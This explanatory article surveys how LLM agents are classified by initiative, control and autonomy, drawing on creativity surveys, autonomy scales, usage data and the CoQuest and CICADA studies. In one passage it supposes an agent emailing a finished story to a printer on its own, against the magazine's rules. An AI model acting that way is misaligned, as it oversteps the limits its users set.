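# Initiative and control in LLM agents: from following instructions to setting their own sub-goals

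## Reactive and proactive agents, initiative and control

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) describes the loop as observe, reason, act. The agent reads a file, a web page or a message, the model works out what to do, and the agent clicks, runs a command or writes back, with no person scripting each step. LLM agents differ in how much they start by themselves and in who judges whether their work is good enough. A reactive agent waits for a request and does what it specifies, while a proactive agent forms intermediate aims, starts steps or offers help without waiting for an instruction.

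Suppose a magazine editor needs a 2,000-word short story about a lighthouse keeper. Working with a reactive agent, she asks for some plots, picks one, asks for an opening scene, finds it slow, asks for a quicker one, and continues this way until the story is done. The agent may write every word, but it does nothing between her requests, and she decides when each scene is finished.

A proactive agent can break the same request into sub-goals, which are intermediate aims that serve the larger one. It might settle the plot, find out how a keeper tended the lamp in 1890, write a draft and cut it to length, starting each step without asking. It might also pass the historical research to a second agent and the criticism of the draft to a third. This would be a multi-agent system, in which several agents, sometimes alongside humans, work on one task and exchange messages or results. The critic might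 send the ending back twice, and the editor would not see the story until it was finished.

To see the difference, we can ask who sets the goal, who divides it into sub-goals, who starts each step, who judges the result, and who can stop or undo it. Both times, the editor set the goal and could refuse to print the story. The agents took over dividing the work, starting the steps and judging the drafts.

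### Initiative, control and authority

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this contrast into a scale in *Creativity in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey of systems that generate text, images and ideas. They define an agent's proactivity as the degree to which it "initiates, guides, and owns creative actions", and divide it into two parts. Initiative belongs to whoever begins a step or carries it further, and control belongs to whoever decides if the result is good enough. Agents at the reactive end wait for explicit prompts and follow them. Agents at the proactive end form sub-goals, hand out subtasks and evaluate their own work without a human cue.

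Initiative and control often don't rise together, so placing agents on a single scale can be misleading. The assistant in *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) follows what happens on a user's computer, predicts what the user might want done, and proposes it. If an email suggests a meeting, for example, the agent offers to schedule one. The agent takes a lot of initiative, but the user decides whether each proposal was worth making by accepting or rejecting it.

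In one multi-agent debate system that Lin and colleagues review, two agents argue for and against a position over several rounds while a third acts as judge. The judge has control without initiative, since it starts no line of argument but decides whether to accept the others' work. In LLM Discussion, another system they review, agents with different personas prompt one another, argue over ideas and settle on final proposals, so the agents have both initiative and control. With the simplest creative tools, a person types a prompt or a correction at every stage, and the agent has neither.

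Control is harder to define than initiative. Even the assistant built by Lu and colleagues decides whether to propose anything at all, and their scoring counts silence as correct when the user needed no help. They also trained a separate model on people's decisions to accept or reject proposals, and used it in place of the user during testing. It reproduced the human decisions with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) of 91.8%. When a model applies a standard that people supplied, it is somewhat unclear whether the model or the people are doing the judging.

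People disagree about what good initiative looks like, so it matters whose standard is used. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to look for information that a task requires but the user never mentioned. Two people rated questions of the kind the agent might ask. They agreed in 88% of cases on whether a question addressed a need left unstated in the request, but in only 68% on which of two questions was better. The gap was wider after correction for chance (0.76 against 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two raters are very few, but the result fits the distinction between whether an agent went beyond its request, which one can more or less observe, and whether it did so well, which depends on the judge.

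Judging is also different from authority, which is the right to approve, stop or undo an action. Someone other than the judge can hold that right. The critic agent may judge the lighthouse story good enough, and the editor may still reject it. Lin and colleagues combine the two ideas when they write that humans keep "full evaluative authority" in systems like Scideator, a tool that shows researchers candidate hypotheses to review, change and check against the literature. The distinction makes little difference in Scideator, where the researcher both judges and decides, but it starts to matter when agents do the judging.

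*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) formally defines an action as proactive if no current instruction prompted it and the agent's own reading of the situation passed a threshold for acting. The action is governed if policy also permits it. If an agent emails the finished story to a printer on its own, against the magazine's rules, the action is proactive but also a violation. What an agent may do unprompted depends on the user. The simulated users in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) have different delegation policies: the "Reviewer" wants to approve changes explicitly, the "Planner" allows preparation within the stated task, and the "Operator" delegates specified actions entirely. The Reviewer may therefore object to an unprompted step that the Operator would welcome.

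### Older uses of the words

The vocabulary is about thirty years old, and one of the words has changed meaning. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) listed four properties of a software agent: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Reactivity meant that an agent perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes. Pro-activeness meant goal-directed behaviour in which the agent takes the initiative. They treated both as desirable properties that a single agent should have.

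One of the three imagined scenarios that open their article has both at work. A digital assistant notices an email accepting its user's paper for a conference and alerts the user. Without prompting it then looks into travel arrangements, and a short time later presents the cheapest and most convenient options. It has reacted to an event and taken the initiative in the same stroke. (It has also stopped at a list of options, which leaves the booking to the user.)

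In *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter, Wooldridge explains that it is easy to build a program that only pursues goals or one that only responds to events. Any ordinary procedure in a programming language pursues a goal, on the assumption that conditions won't change while it runs and that the goal will stay worth reaching. Balancing the two behaviors is hard, and he doubts that many humans manage it. Some managers continue a project long after it has lost its point, while others switch between projects and finish none. Similarly, if the editor mentions halfway through that the issue's theme is now deserts, an agent that still finishes its lighthouse story on schedule shows initiative but produces a story of little use to the editor.

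The 2025 survey's scale and the 1995 list use "reactive" in different senses, so they do not really contradict each other. Lin and colleagues call an agent reactive if it waits for a prompt, whereas a highly reactive agent in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense could be busy all day with nobody prompting it. The older usage survives in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), which treats reactive and proactive behaviour as complementary modules. Reactive behaviour responds to the world, while proactive behaviour keeps the agent itself in working order, for instance by making sure its resources do not run out.

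User-interface researchers in the 1990s disagreed about how much initiative software should take. One camp wanted agents that would sense what a user was doing and automate it, and another wanted better tools that left the user in direct command. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz argued for combining the two approaches. His test case, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened, estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment, and then did nothing, asked, or filled in the calendar, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks. In *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, Marti Hearst defined the approach as a flexible strategy in which each side, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most suitable moment. Her example was AIDE, a program that helped people explore a dataset, making its own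 suggestions and also taking guidance about what to do next. On this view, initiative passes back and forth between the user and the machine as they work, so the machine has no fixed share of it.

Dialogue researchers were meanwhile dividing initiative into kinds. In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown (1997) separated dialogue initiative, the lead in setting what the conversation is about, from task initiative, the lead in developing the plan. A reply that only points out that a proposal won't work takes dialogue initiative, while one that also proposes what to do takes both. Chu-Carroll and Brown likened this to a distinction between control and initiative that Jordan and Di Eugenio had drawn the same year. Those terms resemble the pair in the 2025 survey, but "control" here is closer to steering a conversation than to judging a result.

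### Anticipating needs and pursuing goals

Present-day writers use "proactive" for at least two different abilities. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, sort the literature accordingly. Anticipatory systems infer what a user will probably need next and bring it up before the user asks, as when the assistant notices John's email. Planning systems receive a goal and pursue it through steps of their own making, as the story-writing agent does. (They treat mixed-initiative systems as a further group, whose main business is to regulate who acts, when and how strongly.)

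Anticipation and planning fail in different ways. An anticipatory system has to guess the goal from patterns it has some record of, so it does well on routine tasks and badly on anything its user has never done before. A planning system knows the goal, or at least has read the user's wording of it. According to Kaur and colleagues, its typical danger is that it commits to its course. If it has misunderstood the task, it keeps going, and each competent step takes it further in the wrong direction and may hide evidence of the mistake.

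Levy and colleagues describe a customer-service case close to the border between planning and anticipation. A customer wants the boots in a pending order changed to size 8 in the same material. She gives her name and ZIP code but has neither the order number nor the email address on the account. Before training, the agent relies on her for the missing details, asks for them sixteen times, and never changes the boots. After training, the same model uses her name and ZIP code to look up the account, then finds the order and the size-8 boots, and completes the task. Levy and colleagues call it horizontal proactivity when an agent pursues something the situation already points to, such as the account, and vertical proactivity when it pursues something that only a new finding reveals, such as the order inside the account. Nobody told the agent to look up either. An agent that offered her matching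 socks would be anticipating, but this one was planning, because both lookups were steps toward the change she had asked for.

Kaur and colleagues make a more general criticism that also applies to the survey's scale. They argue that proactivity "is not a single axis of capability", because watching, suggesting, acting reversibly and acting irreversibly require nearly the same autonomy but carry very different risks. In their view, an agent should commit to a step only as far as its understanding of the situation justifies. Their position paper reports no experiments and doesn't explain how to measure that understanding, but the point about reversibility holds without such a measure. Two agents with the same initiative and control over a draft would get the same rating on the scale, even if one saved the draft to a folder and the other published it.

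### Autonomy and the choice of goal

Proactivity is different from autonomy, though the two are easily confused. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) defines autonomy as the ability to act without supervision, and proactivity as deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. A coding agent that receives a bug report, works on it for six hours and submits a repair is highly autonomous, but it isn't proactive because someone told it to start. An assistant that notices a failing test and asks whether to investigate is proactive, even though it has done almost no unsupervised work.

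Bui and Evangelopoulos define proactivity more narrowly than Lin and colleagues. The agent with the bug report will have formed dozens of sub-goals in six hours, which counts towards proactivity in the survey but not for Bui and Evangelopoulos, who care about how the work starts. They distinguish three levels. Reactive agents run when a developer prompts them, and scheduled agents run at set times or on set events, such as a new entry in a bug tracker. Situation-aware agents follow events continuously, weigh whether an interruption is worth it, can choose to stay silent, and learn from the developer's response. When Bui and Evangelopoulos reviewed public material on five deployed coding agents in spring 2026, they placed one at the reactive level and four at the scheduled level. They found no documentation that any of the five calculated how disruptive an interruption would be or treated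 silence as a choice. Vendors do not document everything, so this is weaker evidence than a test of the products. It does show that an agent can run every night with nobody at the keyboard while whoever wrote the schedule still makes every decision about when it starts.

Published scales of autonomy tend to blur the distinction between initiative and supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale that ranks agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an "operator" and agents act only when invoked, which describes their initiative. At the next level, the user is a "collaborator" and the agent can work independently through longer tasks, which describes how it is supervised. A system that moved up one level could therefore have changed in either initiative or supervision.

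A self-directed agent chooses its own goal as well as the steps towards it. The story-writing agent decided how to write a story but not whether to write one. Clear examples of self-directed agents are scarce, but *GenericAgent* (2026) documents an overnight session that comes close. The session began when the system detected that the user had been away for more than thirty minutes. The agent was given no task, so it picked its own and carried them out. The timing was automatic, and therefore not proactive in Bui and Evangelopoulos's sense, but the agent chose what to do. Even that choice was limited, since it drew on built-in routines for patrolling the system and improving itself. Arguably, the developers had set a very broad goal and the agent chose specific tasks within it.

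The developers also kept the authority. Their policy allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible local maintenance, but ruled out payments, external publishing and destructive system changes. Kaur and colleagues describe such an arrangement as an "inverted doughnut", a model borrowed from research on initiative at work. Its core contains prescribed duties where deviation is unwelcome, and the ring around it is where people may experiment because their mistakes can be corrected. Anything beyond the outer edge is overreach. Employees learn these limits from colleagues, norms and occasional reprimands. Agents mostly lack those signals, as Kaur and colleagues point out, so the policy for the overnight session had to set the limits before the user left.

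## How a system is placed on the spectrum

Lin and colleagues place a system between reactive and proactive by dividing the creative workflow into three phases and asking how much the agents do in each. In planning, someone sets the objectives, breaks them into subtasks and sets up the pipeline that will produce the material. In the process phase, humans and agents produce, exchange and revise drafts, sketches or ideas. In decision making, someone compares the results and picks one. For the lighthouse story, planning would cover the plot and the list of scenes, the process phase would cover writing and rewriting, and decision making would cover choosing a version to print.

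Real systems often mix the phases. StoryVerse, for example, alternates between an author's outline and a simulation of the characters, so planning and writing happen together. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this but separate the phases for clarity.

### Two axes for three phases

The survey's main figure places systems by how proactive the agents are in the process phase and in decision making. A system in which people prompt every stage and choose the result is low on both axes, while a pipeline of agents with no people is high on both.

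Lin and colleagues' figure has no axis for planning because agents did so little of it in the systems they reviewed, which they suspect is due to LLM agents' "low confidence in autonomous planning". This is probably a fair description of the literature up to 2025, since most frameworks left objectives, roles and protocols to people. But the survey includes exceptions. In VirSci, a simulated team of scientists, a "team leader" agent picks collaborators from a database of researchers, defines the research topic and assigns the tasks. Google's Co-Scientist has a supervising agent that sets priorities among specialist agents. The survey's text places both systems towards the proactive end for planning, but the figure cannot show this.

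Leaving out the planning phase matters because two of the five questions about who does what (who sets the goal, and who divides it into sub-goals) belong almost entirely to it. Two systems could differ on both and still occupy the same point in the figure.

### The colour levels

An appendix to the survey sorts the systems by colour, on a rainbow scale from red (most proactive) to purple (least). At the red level, agents do everything, including discussion and peer review, without human guidance or feedback. The example is MaCTG, a team of programming agents that goes from first ideas to validated code on its own.

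Yellow and green mark systems in which people intervene slightly and their input helps shape the output. Co-Scientist belongs here because its users can add ideas to the agents' shared workspace. So does CollabStory, in which several LLMs take turns writing a story from brief human instructions and the text so far.

The next level down is medium, which has no colour in the appendix. Humans and agents work as peers in the process phase, but humans do the final evaluation to guard against ethical hazards and unexpected outcomes. Blue marks systems that follow data or act beyond direct instructions, such as ContextCam, which draws on the weather and nearby sounds when it makes images, and Colin, a storytelling system that starts by asking its own questions. At the purple level, people use an LLM mainly to get ideas from angles they might have missed, and do the rest themselves. Lin and colleagues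 think this produces good results but puts too much load on designers.

The blue level is confusing because one colour represents two axes. On a rainbow scale, blue should rank just above purple, yet the appendix describes blue systems as showing "a higher level of proactivity", chiefly in the process phase. A system can be proactive during the work but leave the choice of result entirely to people, and a single position on a rainbow can't show both. The medium level has the same problem, since it combines a middling score for process with a low one for decision making.

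The colours also don't show whether someone can stop the agents. If two teams of agents write and approve the lighthouse story unaided, but one team's editor has a button that halts the work, both teams are still red. This is because the survey's "control" covers who judges an action, and the editor judges nothing until she presses the button.

*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025), which reviews 172 papers on human-AI co-creation and neighbouring fields, divides control differently, into autonomy (who chooses the creative action), initiative (who contributes unprompted) and authority (who makes the decisions and directs the process). A system is placed on a separate scale for each, from fully human to fully AI. In one example, a drawing program keeps offering ideas that the user may accept, change or ignore, so it has full initiative and no autonomy. Another example is a storytelling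 program with full autonomy and no initiative, because it waits for a theme and then tells the whole story without letting the user adjust it. Authority has its own scale, though it covers more than a right to stop or undo.

### A drawing program with no judge

CICADA, a drawing program from the University of Sydney, is the hardest case for the survey's idea of control. Ibarrola, Lawton and Grace (2022), in *A Collaborative, Interactive and Context-Aware Drawing Agent for Co-Creative Design*, built it to develop a partial sketch. The user draws some strokes and types a prompt such as "a dog". CICADA adds a surplus of new strokes, many of them starting on or near the user's own, and then adjusts the drawing in small steps to reduce a single number, called the loss:

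L = L_s + L_b + L_Ω

L_s measures how badly the picture fits the prompt. CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with text, converts the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers, and L_s falls as the two lists become more alike. L_b penalises changes to the position, colour or width of the user's strokes, and L_Ω penalises changes to how the picture looks outside the region where the user wants new drawing. At each step the program calculates which small change to the strokes would lower L fastest, and makes it.

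CICADA also has to remove unneeded strokes. Ibarrola and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for which strokes a drawing needs, and that people judge this subjectively. Their program scores each stroke on how much worse the drawing would fit the prompt without it and on how close it lies to the user's strokes, then deletes the lowest-scoring strokes. Closeness matters because a score for fit alone might delete details such as a pattern painted on a mug, since the drawing would look just as much like a mug without the pattern.

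Lin and colleagues rate this kind of selection low-to-middle on proactivity because no independent agent assesses the drawing. But no human assesses it either, at least while CICADA is adjusting and deleting strokes. The survey defines control by who judges, on a scale from humans to agents, whereas CICADA evaluates the drawing with a formula.

Suppose someone replaced the CLIP score with an LLM that marked each drawing out of ten, and kept the drawings that passed a threshold. The system would then get a higher rating in the survey because it would have a judge agent, even though the human's share of the work would not change.

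The survey's choice has some merit. A loss function applies criteria that its designers fixed in advance, whereas an LLM judge can produce reasons that nobody gave it. If control means discretion, CICADA has much less of it than its designers, who set the weights in L_b before the drawing begins. Those weights determine how the user and the program divide the work. High weights keep the program close to the user's strokes, and low weights let it redraw them. The weights can differ from stroke to stroke, so the program can change more where the user is less sure.

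People judge the drawings when CICADA runs inside Reframer, an interface for sketching together with the program. *Agentive Collaboration with Creative AI* (Grace et al., 2023) describes how users can change the sketch or the prompt while the program is drawing, and the program responds to the changes immediately. Users can also control the drawing's history and confine a prompt to one region. A planned "machine-led" mode for people who are stuck would offer several ways to continue, such as a fluffier or friendlier dog, and let the user pick. In Reframer, then, the user sets the goal, both the user and the program start steps, the formula scores the drawing from moment to moment, and the user judges whatever appears and can change it. Whether the system has a human judge depends on whether one rates the algorithm alone or together with its interface.

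Reframer also gives reason to doubt that a system has a fixed position on the spectrum. One researcher documented his own use of it, and seven practising designers then tried it. It sometimes felt like a collaborator whose interjections were worth following, but at other times its incomprehensible changes got in the way. Grace and colleagues concluded that users move between working with the program as a partner and controlling it tightly as a tool. They prefer to say that a system has the capacity for mixed-initiative interaction, rather than that it is mixed-initiative. A rating of Reframer would therefore have to describe either its average initiative over a session or the most initiative it can take. *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (2026), a later drawing study that chose a single-initiative design instead, reports that some users found the shared initiative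 "unfamiliar" and "confronting".

### Two story-writing systems with equal scores

A worked example shows how much a single rating can hide. Imagine two systems for writing the lighthouse story, called Ghostwriter and Gatekeeper.

Ghostwriter proposes an outline unprompted, drafts the scenes, and offers three endings. The editor decides whether the outline and each scene are good enough and chooses which ending to print. With Gatekeeper, the editor writes the outline, the scenes and the three endings herself. The agent does nothing until she submits something, but then it decides whether the outline and scenes pass, and it chooses the ending.

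We can score each system on initiative and control in each of the three phases, giving 0 if the human has it, 1 if the human and the agent share it, and 2 if the agent has it.

| Phase | Ghostwriter: initiative | Ghostwriter: control | Gatekeeper: initiative | Gatekeeper: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Process | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Decision making | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

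Ghostwriter and Gatekeeper both score 6 out of 12, with equal scores in every phase, but they divide the work in opposite ways. In Ghostwriter, the agent produces material for the editor to assess, while in Gatekeeper the editor does all the writing and the agent assesses it. An agent with poor taste would waste the editor's time in Ghostwriter, but in Gatekeeper it would decide what the magazine publishes.

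Lin and colleagues do not add up points like this, and the two systems would probably appear in different places on their figure. In practice they rate decision making by who evaluates and selects, so Ghostwriter would rate high on process and low on decision making, and Gatekeeper roughly the reverse. Combining the two axes into one colour or one overall level hides this difference.

The figure would not show some other differences. If the editor took over Ghostwriter's outline and nothing else changed, the system's point would not move, because planning has no axis. Gatekeeper's point would not move either if the editor gained the right to overrule it, although this is perhaps the most important fact about the system for her. The grid also has no cell for the right to overrule.

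Adding the scores is questionable because a 2 does not represent twice as much agency as a 1, and one decision at the end can matter more than a hundred small steps before it.

### Scales built around the user

Engineers have ranked automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles to the levels of driving automation that regulators now use. For LLM agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the role left to the user.

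| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plan the work, and invoke or approve each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Give feedback, request changes, pause the agent |
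| 4 | Approver | Works alone until something blocks it or an action needs approval | Approve or reject, supply passwords, set conditions for approval in advance |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues compare all five levels using the same request, model and tools. A user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan directly and keeps some of the analysis for herself. At level 3, she can only ask for changes to the plan. When it is time to write the report, a level 3 agent may ask what she wants from it, a level 4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it, and a level 5 agent delivers a finished report.

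The last column of this scale lists a way to intervene at every level, which the survey's colours leave out. Even the observer, who has no say in the work, can switch the agent off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* omits the off-switch when it restates level 5, where the user "only has the ability to monitor". At level 1, it describes the operator as directing all of the agent's actions and omits the suggestions that the agent may offer unasked.

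The scale does not measure initiative. In the example, the level 1 agent follows the user's activity on the computer and proposes search queries as soon as she opens a search engine. It takes about as much initiative as the assistant built by Lu and colleagues, but it has the lowest autonomy on the scale because it carries nothing out without approval. A level 5 agent may do nothing until someone sends it a request.

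Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision, while a far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An autonomy level therefore applies to a particular configuration of an agent. They propose that a third party certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

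Their proposed test for autonomy is hard to reconcile with this separation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and if it succeeds often enough, it is rated level 5. Otherwise, a standby user starts approving and rejecting its actions, then advising it, and so on until it succeeds. The help it needed determines its level. The test would therefore measure competence again, since an agent that consults nobody and gets most of its tasks wrong would be rated low in autonomy even though it works unsupervised.

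A low autonomy level guarantees human involvement only if the user is human. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and that can be another AI. If a coordinator agent asks a second agent to research lighthouse lamps in 1890, the coordinator is the second agent's user. The second agent could then be placed at a low level because it consults the coordinator at every step, even if no human is involved.

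The same label can refer to the user on one scale and the AI on another. *Defining AI Agents* compares the five user roles with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the role of the AI. In "AI as a consultant", the AI takes on a substantive role only when a human invokes it, whereas in "user as a consultant", the agent leads and the human waits to be asked. A product description that mentions a "consultant" level could mean either.

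### Autonomy task by task

One way to avoid averaging over a whole system is to rate each kind of task separately. The ZGCM Team (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, did this for their own work. They had trained a language model with 7 billion parameters and used AI agents throughout, from cleaning the data to deploying the finished model. Nine core contributors then rated the agents' autonomy in eleven kinds of task, on five levels:

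- L1: humans direct and carry out the work, and AI helps with single steps.
- L2: AI runs procedures that humans have specified.
- L3: AI adapts and manages routine work, and humans approve consequential decisions.
- L4: AI plans, carries out and revises the work within objectives that humans set.
- L5: AI also identifies the objectives, and coordinates work across stages without routine human direction.

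When the task is running experiments, an L2 agent launches them from fixed templates. An L4 agent receives a research objective and a budget, then plans, monitors, repairs and analyses one experiment after another. An L5 agent would decide what to investigate. L4 and L5 therefore differ as a proactive agent differs from a self-directed one, and the survey's colours do not mark this difference. A team of agents with no human in its pipeline could be red in the survey and still be at L4 because a human wrote the brief.

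The team rated experimentation and deployment at L4, the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms at L2, and the other seven tasks at L3. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was an L5, for experimentation. The contributors concluded that a single level would describe the whole workflow poorly, and the spread of ratings supports them. An average of about L3 would hide the fact that agents ran the experiments more or less alone while people still designed the model. The ratings also make the survey's missing axis look dated, because by September 2026 at least one team considered its agents able to plan a series of experiments, given an objective.

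The *ZGCM-1* ratings are the contributors' opinions, which sometimes differed. For model evaluation, seven contributors chose L4, one chose L3 and one chose L1, even though all nine had worked on the same project with the same agents. The team settled on L3. It also warns that the levels only indicate order, so small differences between average ratings mean nothing.

### Where ordinary use falls

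The Human Agency Scale, introduced by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, describes how much human involvement a task needs. At H1 the AI handles the task entirely on its own, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. At H3 the human and the AI work as equal partners and do better together than either does alone. At H4 the AI needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. The numbering is the reverse of Feng and colleagues' scale, where 5 means the least human involvement. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not inherently better, since different tasks suit different levels.

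The scale was first used in a survey that asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much collaboration with an AI their tasks would need. H3 was the most common answer in 45.2% of the occupations. The survey recorded what workers wanted and expected in early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what people do when they use an AI.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same scale to 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website, sampled between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic ran them through Clio, a tool in which a model labels each conversation and researchers see only aggregated results. Of the conversations that received a level, 72% were at H4, which the study describes as "human leads, AI assists". Another 18.2% were at H1 or H2, where the AI does the task with little or no human input. The remaining 10% or so were at H3 or H5.

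The share of conversations at H1 or H2 varied widely by task. It was 58.7% for making slide decks, 53.3% for converting document formats and 42.9% for creating spreadsheets, but only 4.9% for personal medical guidance and 4.2% for troubleshooting consumer hardware. The researchers suggest that people hand over work when the output is easy to specify and mistakes are easy to catch. But nearly every category contained conversations across the whole scale. Many people kept the lead even when making slides, which suggests that the level is partly the user's choice.

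In 41% of all conversations, users asked for the entire output in one go, the lowest score for breaking up a task. Since this 41% and the 72% labeled H4 add up to 113%, at least one conversation in ten must have been in both groups. In those conversations, the human was rated as leading but left the AI to divide the work, so the 72% doesn't prove that people run these collaborations step by step.

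People seem to have kept more of the judging. They most often reworked the AI's output substantially, in 46% to 60% of conversations depending on the stakes. They used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those with the highest stakes. The true figures for unchanged use may be lower, because people can edit a text after they leave the chat. On this evidence, the typical user sets the goal, often leaves the AI to divide up the work, and then changes the output.

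The H4 label is ambiguous. The instructions to the labelling model call the category "human leads, AI assists" but define it as the AI requiring human input to complete the task. A conversation can fit that definition without fitting the name. If a user has to paste in last year's sales figures before the AI can plan and write a whole report, the AI requires human input, but it is hard to say that the human leads. Some of the 72% may be conversations of this kind, but the published totals do not count them separately.

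The sample also covers only the chatbot. It leaves out the systems with the most initiative, agent products such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which Shao and colleagues say are part of a large and growing share of AI use for work. In a chat the user normally writes first, so an agent that starts a task unasked would rarely appear in the data. All the data come from one company's users, and the shares could be quite different elsewhere.

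Finally, the labels depend on the accuracy of the model that assigned them. To test the instructions, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations for each attribute, taken from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until they matched every time. Because the instructions were tuned on these conversations, the perfect match is weak evidence that the model labeled a quarter of a million others correctly, and privacy rules prevented a direct check on the Claude data. People also find the scale hard to apply. When AI experts rated tasks on it for the 2025 study of workers, their agreement was 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

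## CoQuest: one research tool with two levels of AI initiative

*CoQuest* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an LLM agent that helps people develop research questions in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. The agent has two settings. In one, it stops after each round of questions and waits for the researcher. In the other, it keeps refining its own questions. Comparing these settings isolates the effect of initiative better than comparing two separate systems, which usually also differ in other ways, such as the model, interface and task. Twenty researchers tried both settings.

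### How CoQuest produces a question

Liu and colleagues first interviewed four doctoral researchers. One compared developing research questions to drawing a mind map, in which broad questions branch into narrower ones, so the team made CoQuest's main panel a mind map. When the user selects a question, a second panel shows related papers from a fixed collection of 2,043. A third shows the agent's reasons for each question.

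The agent runs on GPT-3.5 and works in a cycle of thinking, acting and observing. In the "think" step, the model reads the user's idea and any feedback, and picks one of four actions: summarise related papers, imagine use cases, narrow the scope, or compare the idea with existing work. In the "act" step, the program carries out that action, for instance by searching the collection. In the "observe" step, the program adds the results to the model's context, and the model then writes new questions.

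Liu and colleagues illustrate how CoQuest is used through Jamie, an imaginary doctoral student who knows about online learning but little about augmented reality (AR), which overlays digital images on the real world. Jamie types "Using AR to promote brainstorming" and asks for research questions. One is about designing "social AR", a term Jamie has never seen, so Jamie reads some of the papers listed with it. Jamie then types a comment asking why AR matters for group brainstorming, and the next round includes a question about spatial design. To see where that question came from, Jamie clicks the line joining the two questions. This shows the agent's reasoning, which described online learners arranging their ideas in a virtual space.

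### Three questions side by side or in a chain

In the breadth-first setting, one click produces three questions, all developed from the same starting point. The agent then waits until the user clicks again, with or without a comment. In the depth-first setting, one click also produces three questions, but the agent refines the first into the second and the second into the third without input from the user. Liu and colleagues count the depth-first setting as more initiative.

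In both settings, the researcher sets the topic and makes the first click, so neither is proactive in Bui and Evangelopoulos's sense. The researcher also judges the questions, and can delete any of them or start a new branch from it. With breadth-first, the researcher picks a direction before the agent goes further. With depth-first, the agent starts the second and third steps itself, building two more questions on the first one before the researcher has assessed it. Depth-first therefore gives the agent more initiative but leaves control with the researcher, who exercises it later.

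### What the researchers preferred

The participants were current or recent graduate students from eight institutions. Each used one setting to explore AI and crowdsourcing and the other to explore virtual and augmented reality in education. Liu and colleagues balanced the order and pairing of settings and topics. Participants rated at least six questions per task as they worked and answered a survey after each task. All the ratings used five-point scales.

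| | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions created | 276 | 228 |
| Trust in the system | 4.15 | 3.5 |
| Feeling of being creative | 3.78 | 3.18 |
| Participants who explored other questions while waiting | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Twelve of the 20 participants said they preferred breadth-first. They could compare three options at a glance and choose which to pursue, and all three came with the same explanation. The depth-first chains were harder to follow. When one participant gave the agent the topic "crowdsourcing and AI", the agent introduced medical diagnosis in its second question and dropped it in the third.

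Participants felt more creative with breadth-first, but they rated the depth-first questions as more novel and more surprising. Some called the unexpected turns "insightful" or "impressive", although one found them "surprising in a negative manner". Participants may have felt more creative with breadth-first because choosing a direction feels like creative work, and the agent did more of the choosing in depth-first.

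### How strong the evidence is

The people who developed the questions also chose which ones to rate and rated their novelty themselves. No outside expert checked the ratings. A question can seem novel to a student who is new to AR even if everyone in the field already knows it.

Depth-first may also have had an advantage unrelated to who refined the questions. Participants rated questions as more novel the further down a branch they were (a correlation of 0.41), until the ratings seemed to drop at about the ninth level. One depth-first click goes three levels down, while a breadth-first click goes down only one. Liu and colleagues' regressions adjusted for topic familiarity and the length of people's feedback, among other things, but not for level. A fairer comparison would take questions from the same level, some refined by the agent alone and some with a researcher choosing at every step.

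The trust result has a similar problem. Each click meant a wait of roughly 30 seconds, and the full set of three questions took longer to arrive in depth-first, so some of the lost trust may have been impatience. However, participants who did something else during the wait reported more control over the system, and Liu and colleagues suggest slowing such tools down on purpose. But people who already feel in control may be more likely to start a second line of questions while the first one loads.

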